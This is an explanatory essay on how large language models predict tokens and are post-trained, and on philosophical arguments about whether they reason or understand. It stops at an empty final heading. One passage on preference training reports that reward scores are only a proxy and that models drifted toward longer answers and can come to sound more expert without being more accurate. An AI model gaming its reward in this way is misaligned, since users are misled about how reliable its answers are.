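# Generating text and abstract reasoning in large language models: the difference, the evidence, and how capabilities are judged

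## What does a language model do when it generates text?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network that takes in text and continues it. A neural network consists of many simple units in layers, and each connection between units has a strength, called its weight, which is stored as a number. During training, the network makes predictions on examples, and an optimisation procedure measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After millions or billions of repetitions, the network does the task well, though nobody has written rules of grammar or facts of geography into it.

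Researchers disagree sharply about what such training produces. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, the philosophers Millière and Buckner (2026) describe two camps. One takes the models' success on hard tasks as a sign of human-like capacities for language and thought, while the other attributes it to memorised text and shallow pattern matching. Hardly anyone denies that the models' answers are often good, but researchers disagree about what good answers are evidence of. Much of this disagreement arises because the models learn by predicting text.

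### Predicting the next token

Before a model can process a text, software cuts it into tokens, items from a fixed vocabulary that may be whole words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary as the possible next one. Next-token prediction is the training task of getting these probabilities right. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers train these models, gives the probability of a whole sequence as a product:

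P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it.

Suppose a language model receives the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", where each word counts as one token. In this invented example, the model gives a probability of 0.55 to "are", 0.30 to "were" and 0.05 to "is", and spreads the remaining 0.10 over the rest of its vocabulary. The software picks a word by laying these probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and drawing a random number in that range. "Are" covers 0 to 0.55 and "were" covers 0.55 to 0.85, so a draw of 0.71 selects "were". The software appends "were" and feeds the longer text back into the model, which gives "missing" a probability of 0.40, and another draw selects it. The probability of the continuation "were missing" was 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12. Software that always took the most probable token would have chosen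 "are", and every later prediction would have depended on that choice.

To generate text, the model repeats this loop until it produces a token that marks the end. The draw is trivial, but the probabilities depend on more than the nearest noun. That noun, "cabinet", is singular, so a model that relied on it alone would favour "is", which here gets only 0.05. To favour "are" and "were", the model has to be sensitive to "keys", further back. Linguists test models on sentences of this sort, and Millière and Buckner report that modern models pass these tests across a wide range of grammatical constructions.

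Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from other tokens to each token's list, giving more weight to the tokens that matter in the context. After the last layer, the model produces a probability for each possible next token. Saying that a model generates text token by token describes only this last step, and doesn't specify whether the layers looked up a familiar phrase, applied a general rule or did something in between.

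In pretraining, the longest stage, the text itself provides the right answer for each prediction, because it contains the actual next token. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. If the text continues with "are", a model that gave it a probability of 0.55 incurs a penalty of about 0.6, and a model that gave it 0.05 incurs a penalty of about 3. The Allen Institute for AI has published the data and code for every stage of its Olmo 3 models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that pretraining used as many as 5.9 trillion tokens.

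### From text predictor to assistant

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does little else on request. Lambert gives an example in which Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base received the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some remarks about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, which developers call post-training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Both models could supply the name, but post-training had changed what the model did with it.

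Post-training usually begins with instruction fine-tuning. Developers continue next-token training on prompts paired with good responses, but count only the errors in predicting the response. OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT used about ten thousand examples, and Tülu 3 used about a million.

Training on human preferences comes next. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. In the classic version, a separate network called the reward model learns from these comparisons to score responses. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses. This stage scores whole responses, whereas pretraining scored one token at a time. Lambert warns that the score is only a proxy for what people want, and that early systems of this kind drifted towards longer answers. People can prefer an answer for its tone or layout as well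 as its accuracy, so this stage can make a model sound more expert without making it more accurate.

When a program can check the answer, developers don't need the reward model. One of Lambert's examples is the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A short program extracts the final number from the response and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs the model's solution on inputs with known outputs. The model produces several answers to each problem, training makes the successful ones more likely, and the cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times over the same problems. Fields that allow such checks, such as coding and formal proof, are called verifiable domains. Lambert writes that the check in the primes example accepts a correct number "regardless of how the model arrived at it", so the training rewards sound steps only to the extent that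 they lead to right answers more often than unsound ones.

Olmo 3 went through these stages in this order. Ettinger and colleagues made two versions from one base model, an "Instruct" version, which answers directly, and a "Think" version, which writes intermediate text before its answer. Post-training took about 9 of the 56 days spent on the larger Think model. Other developers reorder or repeat the stages, and reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the computing.

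### Reasoning models and the software around them

The intermediate text is called a chain of thought. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts how it began in 2022 as a prompting technique. Models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems when users showed them written-out reasoning or just told them to think step by step. Developers have trained reasoning models to do this without prompting. The first was o1, which OpenAI announced in September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). On that year's AIME, an examination for strong American high-school mathematicians, OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74 per cent with one attempt at each. o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on its chain of thought.

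A reasoning model still generates one token at a time. A single pass through the network can do only so many steps in sequence, and some problems need more. Once the model writes an intermediate result into the text, the next pass can use it as input, much as a person uses a scratchpad. Millière and Buckner credit this chain of thought with enlarging the class of problems a model can solve. Researchers disagree about whether the text accurately records how the model reached its answer.

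Many current systems also place the model inside ordinary software, which may run code that the model has written, search a database, return the results as new text, and reject any output that fails a check. Coding agents work this way, and so does Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which relies on Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Melanie Mitchell and Subbarao Kambhampati, who study the limits of reasoning models, told Quanta Magazine that this software is one reason the best systems succeed. A correct result from such a system is therefore weaker evidence about the model alone, because the model may have produced many failed attempts that the checker rejected.

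### What a right answer is evidence of

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is what a system does on a given test, from competence, the underlying ability the test is meant to reveal. Performance can overstate competence, because the test questions or close variants may have been in the training data, or some surface pattern may happen to match the right answers. Performance can also understate competence. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, chosen from types that some model had already failed. The errors included 132 failures to carry out a simple procedure on text, most of them by the smallest models. In 42 of these, the response worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the wrong answer that the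 model could not do the procedure.

Success on a test is better evidence that a model can generalise when the test is less like its training data. A model interpolates when it handles cases like those it trained on, and extrapolates when it handles cases unlike them. The more careful sceptics accept that language models produce new sentences. They claim that the models interpolate well but extrapolate unreliably. Testing this claim requires control over the training data. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, researchers trained models only on text in which the subject and verb were next to each other, and the models still made the verb agree when many words separated them. The models extrapolated, but they were small and the experiment tested only one rule of grammar. The makers of commercial models don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can seldom be sure that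 a problem is unlike anything in it. Researchers also need a way to measure similarity, because a puzzle with new names and numbers may have the same structure as one in the training data.

Arguments about whether models reason often run three questions together:

- Is the output right?
- What process produced it?
- Does the system, or the person using it, understand it?

The primes problem shows how output, process and understanding differ. Suppose a model answers 77. The output is right, since 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19 add up to 77. The model might have done that addition, or it might have recalled the answer, since the exercise is a common one. It might also have forgotten 2 and 7 and wrongly counted 9 as a prime, two mistakes that cancel out. A program that checks only the final number would mark all three processes correct, but only the addition would also work for the primes below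 50. Even a sound process doesn't guarantee understanding, because a pupil who copies a correctly calculated 77 into a workbook may have no idea what a prime is. The right answer is therefore not enough to show whether the model understands primes, which also depends partly on what one counts as understanding.

People on opposite sides of the debate are sometimes answering different questions. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to talk about what the models can do than about why they can do it. That is reasonable for someone who has a proof to check. Mitchell wants models to get the right answer for the right reason, so that people can also trust them in domains where answers can't be verified. Her concern matters most when the output is hard to check, because users then have to rely on the process that produced it.

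There is new evidence from 2026 for both sides. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about a geometry problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) that the company published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December, with a central theorem that Lean accepted. However, Kelly and colleagues found that the five best models they tested were less reliable when asked their easy questions repeatedly. Each model was right on 96 to 98 per cent of single tries, but the five averaged only 85.8 per cent when success meant answering four versions of a question correctly four times each.

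## What counts as abstract reasoning, and what do human experts have?

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about which processes count as reasoning. Their standards range from very demanding to quite lenient, and a model could meet one and fail another. So even someone who knew exactly how a model had reached an answer might not know whether to call the process reasoning.

### A familiar phrase and an unfamiliar argument

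Millière and Buckner use the phrase "Curiosity killed the cat" as an example of association. A model that has often seen "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" learns to produce "cat" there, but this does not help it complete any other phrase.

Compare an invented argument made of nonsense words:

> If the morp is veltish, the dran is quobby. The morp is veltish. So the dran is …

The missing word is "quobby", and a reader can supply it without knowing what a morp is. The argument has the form "if p then q; p; so q", which logicians call modus ponens. Any statements can replace p and q, so the rule works even for made-up words.

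A model could also get "quobby" more simply, by finding the last place where "the dran is" appeared and copying the next word. To tell the two methods apart, a tester can change the second sentence to "The dran is quobby" and ask what follows about the morp. Nothing follows, because the dran might be quobby for some other reason, but a model that only copies would answer that the morp is veltish. The familiar phrase allows a similar test. After a story in which curiosity killed the ferret and the cat survived, a model that relies on habit alone will still complete "curiosity killed the" with "cat".

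### Four standards for reasoning

The most demanding standard comes from the philosopher Paul Boghossian. In *What is inference?* (2012), he describes someone who wakes up, recalls that it rained last night, knows that rain makes the streets wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. For this to be an inference, the thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. It is not enough for the earlier thoughts to cause the later one. Philosophers call this requirement the taking condition.

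Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, illustrates what the condition excludes with a gloomy character who always follows the thought "I am having so much fun" with "But there is so much suffering in the world". The content of the first thought triggers the second, but the character doesn't treat the fun as a reason to believe in the suffering. Boghossian also ties inference to responsibility. We blame people for jumping to conclusions but not for bad digestion, which they don't control. Boghossian argues that machines don't make inferences in this sense, because we hold their designers, builders or users responsible for what the machines do.

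To meet this standard, a language model would need to have beliefs, treat some of them as its reasons for others, and control the inference enough to be answerable for it. Writing "therefore" in the right place wouldn't be enough, because a model trained on human arguments could learn where the word usually goes. Nor would higher test scores, because a machine could write flawless proofs without anyone holding it responsible for them. Boghossian chose this notion of inference to study knowledge and justified belief, and he allows that a looser notion may suit what people call inference in machines and animals.

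The taking condition is controversial even for human beings. One worry, going back to Lewis Carroll, is an endless regress. If a thinker must also believe that the premises support the conclusion, then getting from the premises and that belief to the conclusion looks like another inference, which would need another belief, and so on. Boghossian replies that general states of mind can guide behaviour directly. For example, a tennis player who intends to play a backhand whenever the ball comes to the left doesn't have to reason from that intention at every stroke.

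Another difficulty is that people usually draw conclusions quickly, without consciously thinking about what supports them. Boghossian answers that the taking is tacit in these cases, like a practised user's grasp of how to unlock a phone. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that takings can't plausibly explain all the knowledge we ordinarily think we get by inference. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, draws on research with animals and people to propose an unreflective version of taking. If taking can be tacit or unreflective, it is harder to say what evidence would show that a system lacks it.

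Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, drop conscious endorsement and look for the kind of mental step that all inference depends on. They call it a bare inferential transition. A step from one mental representation to another qualifies when:

- both representations have parts that fit together as the words of a sentence do;
- a rule built into the system leads from one to the other because of how those parts fit together;
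- no outside factor is responsible for the step.

The sentence "Bananas are often yellow" has a right way of dividing into parts, unlike a picture of a banana, any piece of which still shows some of the banana. To count as inference, a step must also follow a logical rule, which applies whatever the subject matter. A mind might have a fixed routine that leads from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet", but following it wouldn't be inference because the routine is only about rain.

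Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum distinguish inference from association partly by what can change each. Someone who learns that bananas are really red will stop inferring that a banana is yellow. An association doesn't respond to reasons, and fades only when the two things repeatedly appear separately. They also cite an experiment in which people saw a sentence of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds and then saw p for a twentieth of a second, hidden among other images so that they didn't consciously notice it. This made q easier for them to process, but seeing a hidden q didn't make p easier to process. A simple association between p and q should have worked in both directions, so the result suggests that people were following modus ponens without being aware of it.

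A language model that met this standard would represent "the morp is veltish" internally with separable parts, and would reach "the dran is quobby" because of how the parts of the premises were arranged. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum define "built into the system" by what the system does, other things being equal, whenever a representation of the right form occurs. This definition seems to allow a rule learned in training and stored in the model's weights.

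Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also separate having a rule from obeying it, which is the distinction between competence and performance applied to logic. A score on a logic test therefore can't settle whether a model makes bare inferential transitions. Even if the model does make them, that wouldn't show that it endorses its own steps. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum imagine a logician who rejects modus ponens in theory but whose mind still follows it. They reserve the term "rich inferential transition" for steps the thinker is also disposed to endorse, by thinking "p, therefore q".

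*Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (Shea, 2021) draws a broader distinction between content-specific and non-content-specific computation. A content-specific computation is reliable only because of the particular things it is about. For example, someone may go straight from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks". This step usually gives a true conclusion about a dog, but it doesn't help with a parrot. A non-content-specific computation applies the same procedure whatever the content. Anyone who can see what follows from "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man" can also see what follows from "All meerkats are skittish, Oleg is a meerkat". The procedure doesn't have to use sentence-like representations or rules of logic. For example, a program could compare each new situation with every stored memory, using the same measure of similarity throughout.

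Suppose a language has only 1,000 simple statements. Pairing each statement with a different one gives 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 sentences of the form "if p then q". A system that learned a separate response for each sentence would need 999,000 responses, while a system that used modus ponens would need one rule. Shea, drawing on Gallistel and King, notes that the number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the input. But once a system that uses content-specific computation has learned a response, it can produce the answer almost immediately.

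To meet Shea's standard, a model would have to use the same internal procedure for morps, meerkats and Socrates. Whether a given network does so is, for Shea, an empirical question. Mixing the two kinds of computation wouldn't disqualify a model, because human thought mixes them too. People recognise a cat using a process that works only for cats, and then use the same concept in arguments that would work for anything. A problem's content can also bias people towards the wrong conclusion.

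The most lenient of the four standards is one that Buckner developed for animals without language. As Millière and Buckner describe it, an animal can reason by judging how similar its situation is to others, using map-like representations and rules of thumb that suit its surroundings. Boghossian repeats two examples from the philosopher Hilary Kornblith that show the kind of flexibility involved. A frog will suck up a pellet of birdshot as if it were a fly, and will do so again each time another rolls past. A nesting piping plover pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away, but stops doing this for a particular animal once it learns that the animal is harmless. Kornblith counts the plover's behaviour as reasoning, but Boghossian does not.

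Millière and Buckner write that a language model reasons in this minimal sense only if general procedures that respond to structure guide its internal steps. Activating memorised pairs of inputs and outputs is not enough, so producing "cat" from habit doesn't count. Producing "quobby" could count if the procedure behind the answer also worked on new cases, even if it was less strict than formal logic and sometimes went wrong.

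*Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (2025) casts doubt on the idea of a sharp line. It places mental steps on a continuum from mere causation to conscious inference in words, and holds that a step's position depends on the kind of system, the information it uses and the task. If this is right, "Do language models reason?" may have no single answer, even for one model. Millière and Buckner find the case for reasoning in models tenuous on accounts like Boghossian's. On the less demanding accounts, they see growing evidence that transformer-based models can meet the requirement, at least in principle.

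### What experts notice

A thinker could meet all four standards and still be poor at solving problems. Logic determines which steps are valid, but not which are useful. From p and q, anyone can infer "p and q", then "p and q and p", and so on forever without getting closer to a solution. Shea raises the same difficulty about human thought. Concepts combine so freely that an enormous number of thoughts might bear on a problem, and a thinker has to find the relevant ones. Psychologists have studied how experts do this by comparing them with novices.

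In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed chess positions to a master, a strong club player and a beginner for five seconds each, then had them rebuild the positions from memory. When the positions came from the middle of real games and had about 25 pieces, the master replaced about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the beginner, and all three replaced only a few.

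The master evidently didn't have a better memory for chess pieces in general. Chase and Simon used the players' glances at the board and the pauses between placements to work out which pieces the players had taken in together. They concluded that a master sees familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, where a beginner sees separate pieces. On their theory, chunks also bring possible moves to mind, so a master can often find a good move without looking far ahead.

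The study had only one player at each level, and the master was out of practice, so it could do little more than suggest this theory. Later experiments found that strong players keep an advantage on random positions, though usually a small one. Even so, much of a chess master's skill seems to consist of recognising familiar patterns, which makes it hard to treat pattern recognition as the opposite of expertise. Part of that skill disappears on boards that no real game would produce. But remembering a position is only one part of playing chess, and a master can still work out the threats on an unfamiliar board.

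Research on physics problems shows more clearly which patterns experts pick out. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight advanced physics doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course to sort 24 textbook mechanics problems by how they would solve them, without actually solving them. The undergraduates and doctoral students made about the same number of groups. The undergraduates tended to group problems that mentioned the same objects, such as springs or sloping surfaces, while the doctoral students grouped problems by the physical principle that would solve them, such as the conservation of energy.

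Three invented problems show the difference:

- A block slides down a smooth ramp. How fast is it moving at the bottom?
- A block rests on a rough ramp. How much friction holds it in place?
- A compressed spring pushes a block across a smooth table. How fast does the block leave the spring?

A novice might group a problem about a block sliding down a ramp with one about a block resting on a ramp, because both involve ramps. A physicist would group the sliding block with a problem about a spring, because in both cases stored energy turns into motion, and would solve the resting-block problem by balancing forces. Both people are recognising patterns, but the physicist's pattern is in the structure of the problem, so it also applies to objects that look quite different.

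Experts and novices differ less neatly than this example suggests. Attempts to repeat the sorting study frequently fail because the result depends heavily on which problems the researchers choose, according to Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer in *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures*. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre asked people to judge whether two mechanics problems would have similar solutions. Experts relied mainly on deep structure but did worse when surface features suggested the wrong answer. Novices relied mainly on surface features, though they could sometimes use the physical principles. Sensitivity to surface features is therefore a matter of degree in people, and finding some of it in a language model doesn't prove that the model can't recognize deep structure.

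### Two meanings of "heuristic"

Experts can recognize what kind of problem they face, and they also have rules of thumb for what to try next. The mathematician George Polya collected many of these in *How to Solve It* (1945), mostly as questions for solvers to ask themselves, such as whether they have seen a related problem, can solve a simpler case, or can work backwards from the result. Polya called the study of such methods "heuristic".

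One of Polya's examples is to find the diagonal of a rectangular box from its length, width and height. A student who is stuck might think of a related problem, the diagonal of a flat rectangle, which Pythagoras's theorem solves. If the base of the box measures 3 by 4, its diagonal is √(3² + 4²) = 5. That diagonal and the height of the box form two sides of another right-angled triangle. With a height of 12, the diagonal of the whole box is √(5² + 12²) = 13. Thinking of a related problem helped the student find this method, but the proof comes from Pythagoras's theorem. Polya compared provisional reasoning, such as the student's use of a related problem, to the scaffolding builders need while they put up a building.

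Experts also act on intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, who had studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who had studied the skilled decisions of fire commanders, agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. Firefighters and nurses can often meet both conditions. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters usually can't, however experienced they are. Kahneman and Klein warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is sound.

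Mathematics and coding seem to offer language models both regular rules and feedback, since a program can check every answer during training. But this feedback rewards any cue that predicts correct answers in training, including cues unrelated to the structure of the problem. In grammar, the noun nearest to a verb is such a cue. Making the verb agree with it gives the right form in many English sentences, because the nearest noun is often the subject. This rule, which Millière and Buckner call a "shallow heuristic", fails after "The keys to the cabinet", where the subject is "keys".

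Researchers use "heuristic" in two nearly opposite senses. For Polya, it is an expert's guide to promising approaches, but in much writing about language models it is a superficial trick that happens to work on familiar cases. Kahneman's earlier research with Amos Tversky added to the confusion by making "heuristics" famous as mental short cuts that lead to predictable errors. Much of the dispute about models confuses these meanings. Mathematicians rely on heuristics all the time, yet a sceptic may conclude that a model isn't reasoning because it relies on them. A defender may reply that experts use heuristics too, but making a verb agree with the nearest noun is nothing like following Polya's advice to look for a related problem.

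An expert heuristic is a rule of thumb, based on an understanding of the field, for choosing which approaches to try. A shortcut is a surface regularity that gives right answers on familiar cases without tracking the structure of the problem. When a heuristic leads to a bad approach, the expert usually finds that it doesn't work and loses only time. A shortcut supplies the answer, so when it fails, the answer is wrong and nothing in the process reveals the mistake. The same cue can be used in either way. A ramp in a physics problem may prompt an expert to consider conservation of energy and then check whether it applies, while a novice may simply apply whatever formula solved the last ramp problem.

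Expert heuristics can still mislead, especially when nobody can carry out the check. Mathematicians often try small cases to see whether a statement looks true, but a pattern can hold for many cases and then fail. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Experts' sense of what is promising can also keep them away from a good idea. Mathematicians had dismissed the approach that later worked in one of the AI proofs of 2026.

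## Does being trained to predict text rule out reasoning?

Several well-known arguments about whether language models reason or understand are based on what a model is, such as a computer program or a network that has learned only from text, rather than on tests of how well it solves problems. Their conclusion is that the model must lack some mental ability, however good its answers look. The most famous of these arguments is decades older than language models.

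### The Chinese room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one such story, a man orders a hamburger at a restaurant, finds it burned, and storms out without paying. Readers can infer that he didn't eat the hamburger, even though this isn't stated in the story, and Schank's programs could answer such questions too. Some researchers held that the programs literally understood the stories. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, called this view "strong AI" and set out to refute it.

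Searle imagined being alone in a locked room with a stock of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols, which he recognises only by their shapes, and the rules tell him which symbols to pass back. To the people outside, the symbols they send in are questions, and the ones he returns are answers as good as a native speaker's. Yet he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running those rules as a program would do nothing that he doesn't do, so he concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

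The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists six replies, including the systems reply. Its proponents concede that the man doesn't understand Chinese but hold that the whole system, including the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some defenders insist that his head would then contain a second system that does. Searle replied that the part of him that reads English knows the story is about hamburgers, while the Chinese part knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle".

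This answer assumes that the man would notice any understanding his activity produced. A thought experiment by David Cole, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Chinese Room Argument*, casts doubt on that assumption. Suppose each of a person's neurons were conscious and thought only in Chinese. The neurons would find it hard to believe that together they produced someone who understood English, even though they did. Cole suggests that we shouldn't trust the intuitions of whoever or whatever carries out the steps.

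Two other replies change the machine. In the robot reply, the computer has a camera and limbs, so its symbols have some connection with hamburgers. Searle answered that the camera's signals would reach the man in the room as more symbols. In the brain simulator reply, the program copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle answered that this would copy the pattern of the firing but not the brain's power to cause understanding. He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines that do, but he offered no test for whether some other machine has the right causal powers.

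Philosophers still disagree about whether Searle was right. But even if he was, his conclusion is about understanding, and he assumed that the room's answers were perfect. His argument therefore gives no reason to expect a language model to fail at any problem. It also applies to every program, not specifically to those that predict text.

The argument also allows for some kinds of reasoning. The rules could include modus ponens, and the man could apply it to any symbols of the right shape. That looks like the general procedure that Shea's standard requires, since it works the same way for morps and meerkats. Searle could object that Shea means a procedure for handling representations, and that the symbols in the room don't represent anything to the system that handles them.

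### A machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a much simpler machine. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into, say, an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would converse as sensibly as its programmers, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. Nobody could build the machine, but that doesn't weaken the argument, because the argument is about what we mean by "intelligent".

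It does matter for the suspicion that language models are such machines. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. There are 50,000 choices for the first token in a string, 50,000 for the second, and so on. The number of possible strings of 100 tokens, a short paragraph, is

50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

Nearly all of these strings are gibberish. But even if only 10 tokens made sense at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ sensible strings, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Olmo 3's pretraining text has 5.9 trillion tokens, so it contains at most 5.9 trillion different 100-token strings. No training text could contain an answer to every paragraph a user might type, and no model could store all those answers.

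Models memorise some passages word for word. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with a trillion weights could store about 450 gigabytes, which is a lot of text but a tiny fraction of what Block's machine would need.

This arithmetic rules out a complete table, but not every unintelligent method. A model could store millions of common phrases and patterns and combine them in some simple way. It would produce new sentences but might have no general procedure for drawing conclusions. Block's point therefore still applies to language models, because good conversation alone doesn't show which kind of process produced it.

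### The octopus and the parrot

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made an argument aimed specifically at language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two English speakers who live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict how the second islander will reply to the first. Then it cuts the cable and starts sending the replies itself.

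The octopus handles small talk well. When the first islander describes a home-made coconut catapult, the octopus can get by with vague praise, because the second islander often replied to news that way. Then a bear attacks the first islander, who has only some sticks and urgently asks how to turn them into a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it has no useful advice to send.

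Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which is usually about something outside language. They call the visible or audible part of language its form. They claim that a system can't learn meaning from form alone.

The story also contains a prediction about behaviour, which has not held up well. When Bender and Koller sent a similar plea about a bear to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, they got useless replies. Current models give sensible advice. Bender and Koller could answer that these models have read a great deal about bears, whereas the octopus had only two people's messages. Their claim about meaning also doesn't depend on the prediction, because a system might give excellent advice about bears without connecting the word to the animal.

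The claim is also limited to systems that learn from form alone. Bender and Koller allowed that a system might learn some meaning from text combined with another kind of information, such as computer code with tests of what the code should do. Post-training now includes running a model's code and rating its answers, so it's debatable whether today's models learn from form alone.

A year later, Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues gave the argument its best-known slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). Much of the paper is about the energy that large models use, the prejudices in their training text, and the harm that can follow when people mistake fluent output for someone's considered words. It also describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely they are to combine, without any reference to meaning,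 and calls such a system a stochastic (random) parrot.

The phrase "stochastic parrot" is mainly about meaning rather than memorisation, as Millière and Buckner point out, though many people take it to mean that models only repeat their training text. New sentences don't refute the claim, because stitching pieces of text together can produce sentences that nobody has written before. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) also distinguish this claim from the one their title rejects, that LLMs only predict the next token. A parrot imitates sounds without predicting anything, while a system that predicts words might, at least in principle, also be sensitive to their meanings.

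Whether a model's words have meaning depends on what gives words meaning. On one view, a name refers to a person or thing because a chain of use leads back to it, and models may inherit such chains from the people who wrote their training text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that literal meaning requires certain intentions, which models can't plausibly have.

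Reasoning doesn't always require knowing what the words refer to. The octopus could learn the pattern of the argument about morps and drans from the telegraph. If Bender and Koller are right, it wouldn't know what its conclusions were about, so it couldn't judge whether the premises were true, but its conclusion would still follow from them.

### Can a model think only about words?

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, draw a stronger conclusion from the fact that models learn from text. They hold that thinkers are rational by nature, meaning that they mostly draw conclusions their evidence supports. If ChatGPT could think, its evidence would consist of facts about words, such as how often "yellow" comes after "bananas are". They argue that this evidence wouldn't support the conclusion that bananas are yellow, because it is about words and not fruit. ChatGPT would constantly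 draw unsupported conclusions like this one, so it would not be rational, and they conclude that it doesn't think.

They consider the possibility that the model's conclusions, like its evidence, are about words. The model might conclude only that "yellow" is the likely next word. Its evidence would support that conclusion, but the model would then be thinking only about tokens, not about bananas.

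One weak point in Stoljar and Zhang's argument is the gap it draws between words and the things they describe. People write that bananas are yellow largely because bananas are yellow, so the words are evidence about the fruit, as tree rings are evidence about past rainfall. Stoljar and Zhang could reply that tree rings are evidence only for someone who knows how trees grow, and that a model has no independent knowledge of how texts are produced. But people's eyes and ears also receive only light and sound, and people can think about bananas without first knowing how vision works.

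Millière and Buckner similarly reply that if some of a model's internal states represent things outside language, its premises are not all about words. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), concede that pretraining does not directly train a model to represent the world, but argue that models do so anyway. Part of their evidence is a network that learned a board game from lists of moves and kept track of the board.

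In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue against the other premise, that thinkers must be rational. A teacher who finds a bad inference in a pupil's homework doesn't decide that the pupil made no inference. Similarly, a model that constantly drew bad conclusions from its evidence would still be thinking, though badly.

However, Gottlieb and colleagues don't believe that models make inferences either. They suggest that if models think at all, they think only by association, which doesn't respond to reasons. An association fades when two things repeatedly occur apart, and it can also weaken when one of them becomes paired with something good or bad instead.

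Gottlieb and colleagues then consider ways to change what a model does. They imagine a model that has learned only the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously". If it later trains on Wikipedia, where "furiously" seldom follows "sleep", its habit of writing "furiously" after "sleep" will fade, as an association would. Low ratings from people can stop a model from calling questions stupid, much as punishment works on a dog. Developers can also make a model's choice of words more random, but that doesn't target any particular step in its thinking. Talking to the model is the hardest case, but Gottlieb and colleagues hold that this doesn't count as changing its mind with reasons.

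Much of the argument depends on that last judgement, which is open to challenge. If a user writes that all bananas in a story are red, a model can use this in its next answer without any change to its weights. This looks more like accepting a premise than slowly losing a habit. The examples from training are weaker evidence than they seem, because they concern how a model acquires a procedure. Long division is the same procedure even if a child learns it through repeated correction.

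### Mistaking the task for the system

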